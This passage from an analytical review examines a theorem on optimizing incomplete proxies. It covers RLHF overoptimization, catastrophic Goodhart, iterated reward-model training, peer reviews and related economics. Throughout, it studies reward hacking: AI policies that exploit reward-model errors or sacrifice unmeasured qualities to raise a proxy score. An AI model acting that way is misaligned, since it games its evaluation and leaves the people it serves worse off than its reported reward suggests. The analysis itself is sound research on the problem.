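With the heavy tail, the policy can achieve an arbitrarily large gain with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true utility is light-tailed, such a small change in the policy can hardly affect it, and average utility stays close to the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimization achieves nothing, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem utility can fall below any given level.

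This weakness is specific to KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty would avoid it in the example above, because the average of an error with finite variance can't rise by more than the error's standard deviation times √χ².

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and true utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's utility grows without bound as the KL penalty shrinks. The result can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, utility is normally distributed with variance 1, and errors occur only when utility lies between −1 and 1. Those errors average zero and have variance 4. Selecting for very high proxy reward then mostly picks mediocre outputs with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that average utility tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, but in either case it doesn't grow without bound.

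In "Catastrophic Goodhart", Kwa et al. cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell when they discuss how likely catastrophic Goodhart is in practice. Kwa et al.'s theorem shows only that bad policies with high reward exist, and ordinary training may not find them. They think it more likely that both reward and KL divergence would become very large. They then note several arguments that extreme optimization of an imperfect proxy can lower utility through trade-offs, and give the "constrained resource scenario" of the 2020 paper as an example. They don't mention the conditions of the 2020 theorem, but they claim only that the loss can happen, and none of their proofs depends on the 2020 result.

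Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to see which kind of tail real reward models have. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards for the written text looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, while the results for random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text also found nothing dangerous. A policy that produced the best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

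These tests suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, though they measured only total reward. If the errors were also independent of utility, overoptimization shouldn't occur, but Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and utility are dependent, so that outputs with large errors also tend to be worse. OpenAI's reward models might also have had heavier tails than the open ones, they add.

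Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has this kind of dependence. In the exponential example the true utility is x + y and the proxy is x, so the error is −y. Once the budget is used up, the robot can raise x only by lowering y, which increases the error. The resource constraint is therefore one possible reason that error and utility are linked, although no one has shown that it is the reason in RLHF.

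### Why the theorem doesn't apply directly to RLHF

The theorem assumes that the proxy ignores some attributes entirely and increases with each of the others. An RLHF reward model instead gives the whole response a single score. That score may reflect nearly everything people care about, but with errors, and it may also reward things they don't care about. The reward model has no list of attributes that would show what the score leaves out.

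The theorem also assumes complete optimization, but RLHF developers usually penalize KL divergence or stop training early. Any positive penalty weight λ leaves some probability on every response the starting model could give. It is also unclear what would correspond to the resource budget. Trade-offs are likely because responses have limited length and readers have limited attention, but a trade-off alone doesn't satisfy the compactness condition.

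A KL limit could act as another kind of budget. Kwa and colleagues sketch a toy model in which a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors in the reward model, and how extreme those errors are. When the KL divergence is fixed and the error is heavy-tailed, the policy can gain more reward by using that divergence to exploit extreme errors than to improve quality. They think utility would probably end up near the starting model's, but they don't prove it.

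### Updating the proxy in practice

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy replaces the proxy before the robot has moved too far. The closest practice in RLHF is iterated training, in which developers collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if k rounds together cover a distance d, the final gold score should be βd log k higher than after a single round. The second round would add 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same and that each round continues from the previous policy.

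In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence when the policy restarted from the original model each round. Some overoptimization remained, and the improvements flattened after three rounds, which roughly fits the shrinking gains in Gao and colleagues' formula. They don't cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper.

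Two choices made the most difference. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the newest ones, and restarting the policy from the original model was safer than continuing from the last round. Continued policies overoptimized early, often failed to recover, and had average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after long optimization.

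In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the principal can repair the damage. If the robot has reached x = 0.69 and y = −5 in the exponential example, the sensitivity of y is about 148 and that of x about 0.5. The principal can therefore make y the new proxy, and an efficient robot will move resources back to y. Such a repair isn't guaranteed in language-model training, although developers can return to an earlier copy of the model.

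Wolf and colleagues' results therefore support updating the proxy, but for different reasons than the 2020 proofs give. Their reward models improved because they learned from comparisons of the policy's current behavior, and no one had to know any sensitivities. The gold model also applied the same standard in every round. If human raters kept missing the same problem, each new reward model would learn to miss it too.

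### Citations and surveys

Outside machine learning, *Law Informs Code* (2022), a legal article on aligning AI with human values, cites the 2020 paper in a footnote. The footnoted sentence describes the mismatch between what a human wants and what an AI does, but does not mention the theorem. The table compares this use with those in the RLHF papers.

| Where the citation appears | What it supports | Are the theorem's conditions mentioned? |
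|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, on extremal Goodhart | Ignoring relevant features can cause unbounded loss | Yes, but not listed |
| Gao and colleagues, related work | Toy models of Goodhart's law give similar curves | No |
| Kwa and colleagues, discussion | Extreme optimization can lower utility through trade-offs | No |
| *Law Informs Code* | Incomplete objectives create an alignment problem | No |

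Two of these citations use the paper to argue that incomplete objectives are dangerous, and the other two use it as background. None uses it to support interactive oversight, even though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that reward design should be "an interactive and dynamic process". Gao and colleagues discuss iterated RLHF at some length without mentioning the paper's proposed remedies.

Recent surveys often use later work to explain reward hacking. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses Goodhart's law to introduce overoptimization and reproduces Gao and colleagues' curves.

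In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which is much closer to the idea of omitted attributes. The hypothesis is that human goals depend on many features, which a reward model compresses into one score, so very different responses, such as a valid proof and a made-up argument, can score the same. Strong optimization then finds responses that keep the score high while lowering their real quality. In presenting the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues and a 2023 survey of RLHF's limitations that Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, but not the 2020 theorem.

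They go further than the theorem when they call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". Losing information doesn't by itself make harm inevitable. Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot still does some good when its proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, and the 2020 theorem guarantees a loss only under special conditions.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of RLHF, is more cautious. It treats reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model, and lists finding the conditions under which optimizing a proxy remains safe as one of the field's most important open problems. The 2020 theorem doesn't supply those conditions even within its own model, because when compactness fails, great harm is no longer guaranteed for every proxy but can still happen.

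## How far do the model's assumptions carry?

The earliest recorded criticism of the model is in the four reviews NeurIPS published alongside the paper. All four reviewers thought the mathematics looked correct, but each objected to some of the model's assumptions.

### The NeurIPS reviews

Reviewer 1 wrote that the strict-increase assumptions were "doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader might think the theorems show more than they do. The reviewer restated Theorem 2 as a near-tautology: moving arbitrarily far is harmless only if the world lets you move arbitrarily far without harm. This omits the less obvious claim that any incomplete proxy forces the robot out of the region where utility is acceptable. Reviewer 1 also disliked additive separability, but in the published paper only Proposition 1 assumes it.

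This reviewer wanted a simpler version with linear utility and a convex constraint. In that version, compactness means that utility must fall in every direction in which the world could move forever within the budget. The exponential example passes this test, and the linear one fails because raising x and lowering y by the same amount leaves utility unchanged. The published theorems still use general functions, although the recommendation example has a linear utility and a convex constraint. Reviewer 1 also thought the setting was too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem, and no later revision changed that.

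Reviewer 2 asked how the model relates to standard ones, such as discrete choice models of people or reinforcement learning models of machines. The published paper doesn't explain this. The gap matters for RLHF, which uses a discrete choice model to turn a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's principal never makes that kind of choice. Reviewer 2 also found it obvious that ignoring some attributes can leave the user much worse off. It is obvious in individual examples, but Theorem 2 covers every incomplete proxy.

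Reviewer 3 questioned the remedies because choosing the most sensitive attributes requires the principal to know the true utility function and the constraint, and a principal who knew the true utility function could simply give it to the robot. This is mostly right, but if the proxy has only one attribute, the principal needs to know only which attribute is the most sensitive at the moment. Reviewer 3 added that the paper had shown that interaction is sufficient, not that it is necessary. The published abstract calls interaction only "desirable".

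Reviewer 4 rejected the whole set-up because it assumes an AI that can perform arbitrary tasks. No such system existed in 2020, the reviewer wrote, and perhaps none ever would. That objection is weaker now. By late 2026 general-purpose models write software and operate tools, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, is largely about such agents. The theorem also requires only a system that can affect the attributes in question, which a recommendation system can do. The reviewer is still right that no current system can bring about an arbitrary feasible state of the world.

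Reviewer 4 also doubted that a single fixed number can represent human preferences, since people have several goals and can't always rank outcomes. The model can address part of this objection. If a few utility functions together describe the principal's preferences, and each meets the compactness condition, Theorem 2 applies to each, and a low enough floor makes the outcome bad according to all of them. The model can't represent preferences that change over time.

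Reviewer 1 raised the score to 7 after Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed to simplify the functions. Reviewer 4 also raised their score, because the paper would now focus more on a near-term problem. Reviewer 3 kept the same score, saying that the response had not really addressed the comments. The meta-reviewer acknowledged the doubts about real-world use but wanted more theory papers that start a discussion by "formalizing accepted lore". That is a good reason to publish the theorem, but it is not evidence that the model fits any real system.

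Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list uncertain preferences, limits on human rationality and the preferences of several people at once as topics for future work. Work on these topics would answer some of the points Reviewers 2 and 4 raised. The list doesn't include a changing world or a proxy with errors.

### Low floors and complete optimization

How low a floor must be to allow net harm depends on where the world starts. Suppose the robot in the exponential example starts at (−1, −1), where utility is −2, and maximizes x. The robot does net good if the floor for y is above about −2.66 and net harm if it is lower.

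The theorem also assumes that the robot optimizes completely. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no trained model does, because a model of finite size can't represent the ideal behaviour exactly, its training data differ from the real world, and training stops before it finds the best available settings.

An optimizer that stops early can still do harm, but the harm has a limit. The table shows the exponential example with no floor, for a robot that starts at (0, 0) and stops after achieving only part of the possible gain in x.

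| Share of the possible proxy gain | Final x | Final y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.347 | −0.53 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.624 | −2.01 | −1.39 |
| 99% | 0.686 | −4.28 | −3.60 |
| 99.9% | 0.692 | −6.58 | −5.89 |

Each time the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of ten, the principal loses about 2.3 more units. These losses are minimums, since a wasteful robot could also destroy y without gaining anything. The loss grows without bound only as the gap approaches zero, but a robot that closes 90% of the gap already does much more harm than one that closes half.

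Maier and colleagues draw a more worrying conclusion from imperfect training. If a model misses its objective, that adds a second gap to the one between the objective and what the developer wanted. Because nobody can tell in advance where further optimization becomes harmful, they call for a principled limit on optimizing general-purpose AI. They also think it plausible that strongly optimizing a proxy will by default make outcomes worse by the developer's standards, but the existence of errors alone doesn't support that. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, true reward dropped in only 19.3% of cases.

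Marklund and colleagues prove a result, which they call Goldilocks' law, that supports limiting how strongly a proxy is optimized. However little information about the true reward a designer can supply, some proxy containing no more than that amount will beat the best uninformed policy if it is optimized at the right strength. This requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Marklund and colleagues prove only that such a proxy and strength exist, so a designer would still have to find them.

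### Trade-offs and a changing world

In the model, raising an attribute always uses budget and lowering it always frees some, but real attributes often rise together. Wang and Huang point out that reasoning effort can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so training for accuracy can improve coherence even if nobody measures coherence. They argue that such overlap reduces the neglect of unmeasured qualities but doesn't end it, as long as some of those qualities are imperfectly correlated with everything measured.

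A link between attributes can also prevent very large losses. Suppose that in the exponential example y can never be more than 1 below x, because x physically depends on y. The robot then stops at about x = 0.38 and y = −0.62, where utility is −0.24 no matter how low the floor is.

The assumption that more is always better has a similar weakness. People want a room to be neither too hot nor too cold, so temperature doesn't fit the model. You could replace temperature with closeness to 20 °C, but then the assumption that reducing an attribute frees resources may fail, because overheating a room reduces closeness and uses energy.

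The model also assumes that the world changes only when the robot acts. Reviewer 3 gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. A robot that must hold every omitted attribute constant would have to keep cutting the tree back. So the first of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies can cause the kind of interference it is meant to prevent. A better rule would compare the world with how it would have developed without the robot, an idea they credit to Armstrong and Levinstein (2017). The robot could then leave the tree alone, but it would need to predict how the tree grows.

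An AI system can also change the people it serves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, describes a simulated recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer what they have already seen. The measure includes the user's original taste exactly but underestimates how much that taste changes. Across 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, the measure and the goal correlated at 0.8. Yet the algorithm that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the algorithm that did best on the goal.

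The result is so dramatic partly because of the scoring formula. An exact match between content and taste earns 100,000 points in one round, which is more than any of these totals, so a single near-match can decide the outcome. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat the simulation as compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

### Errors instead of omissions

The recommender's measure omits nothing but has one number wrong, and most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper is about proxies with errors. They write the measure M as the goal G plus an error, select the options with the highest M, and examine how M and G correlate among those options. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation falls to about zero and further selection is useless. In the strong form, it becomes negative and further selection is harmful.

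The tail of the error determines which form occurs. If G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution with mean 0.1, the weak form occurs. Selecting harder then raises the average G to about 0.90, where it stays.

Now suppose the error follows a power law, with a probability density that falls as the fourth power of its size. If an option needs a score of 10 to be selected, the selected options with G = 0 have an average score of 15, and those with G = 1 have an average of 14.5. Options with G = 0 need a larger error to reach 10, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the average error exceeds it. This is the strong form, but even here the average of G only falls back towards 0.5, its value without selection.

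El-Mhamdi and Hoang must let the error depend on the goal to make the goal fall without limit. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker when the goal is worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's budget also ties the error to the goal. Kwa and colleagues' finding that reward models are light-tailed is therefore evidence against large losses from independent errors, but it has little bearing on losses from trade-offs under such a budget.

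A proxy with small errors is safe to optimize if the errors are small for every option. If the proxy is always within ε of true utility, the option with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best option. A proxy that omits an attribute can't meet this condition when that attribute can fall without limit.

Neth (2026) makes the most direct later criticism in *Against Proxy Optimization*, which examines when maximizing a proxy is harmful and suggests that this harm is a problem for applying decision theory in general. Neth thinks two other conditions capture proxy failure better than compactness does. The exponential example shows how much it matters if, as Neth suggests, a simplified proxy still gives every attribute some weight. Suppose the proxy is x + wy, where the correct value of w is 1, and there is no floor.

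| Weight on y | Final y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.41 | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | −1.70 | −1.11 |
| 0.01 | −3.92 | −3.24 |
| 0 | Falls forever | Falls forever |

Halving the weight on y does little damage, and even one percent of the correct weight keeps the loss bounded. In this example, the loss is unbounded only if the proxy ignores y entirely.

Cross and colleagues' condition for catastrophic proxies that increase with every attribute applies when the set of feasible states is bounded. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. A proxy that increases with every attribute and is guaranteed to bring utility down to η or below exists exactly when some efficient state has utility of η or below.

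Their example is a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If serving the most meals requires sacrificing satisfaction completely, some proxy that gives weight to both will still lead the agent to do that. But the designer would have to get the trade-off badly wrong, as in the one percent row of the table.

### Unmeasured work in economics

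Economists knew long before 2020 that agents neglect what nobody measures. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores might spend less time encouraging curiosity or good behaviour.

Wang and Huang apply this model to AI. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities, each improving with effort at a diminishing rate. The evaluation covers only K of them, with K < N. The agent cares partly about the evaluation and partly about the principal's real goals. Wang and Huang prove that each unmeasured quality gets no more effort than in the best allocation, and that the principal gets less total value than in that allocation.

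For example, suppose an agent divides one unit of effort between two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The best allocation is half each, worth 1.41 in total. If the evaluation covers only the first quality, and the agent gives the evaluation and the principal's goals equal weight, it spends 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the second, worth 1.34. An agent that cares only about the evaluation spends all its effort on the first quality, for a total of 1. This is 29% below the best but better than the zero an idle agent would produce.

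In Wang and Huang's model, the loss is limited because the agent can only withhold effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can also dismantle something the principal already has and use the freed resources to increase the proxy. But their recommendation example is equivalent to Wang and Huang's model if you treat the square of each attribute as the effort put into it. Fully optimizing the proxy in that example gives 14.1 out of a possible 20, again a 29% loss, because the proxy again covers half the attributes.

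Wang and Huang don't cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who don't cite Holmström and Milgrom. "Consequences of Misaligned AI" takes its economics mainly from the theory of incomplete contracts, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already applied to AI. Two groups therefore reached the same basic conclusion from different parts of economics. This makes it more believable that optimizers generally tend to neglect omitted attributes, but it also makes Theorem 1 less original. Wang and Huang have nothing like the compactness condition or the unbounded loss, so those are the more distinctive parts of the 2020 result. They also depend most on the attributes having low minimum values and on complete optimization.

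Wang and Huang assume that the number of qualities grows with the number of pairs of tools an agent can use. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would then cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and at most 10% with 100. Wang and Huang infer that the distortion keeps growing, but their main proposition proves only that some loss exists, not that it increases as coverage shrinks.

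They also argue that a reward model with a single overall score covers only one quality. This can't be right in general, because the principal's total value is itself a single number, and an agent that maximized it would choose the best allocation. The number of scores an evaluator reports matters less than which qualities affect the scores and by how much.
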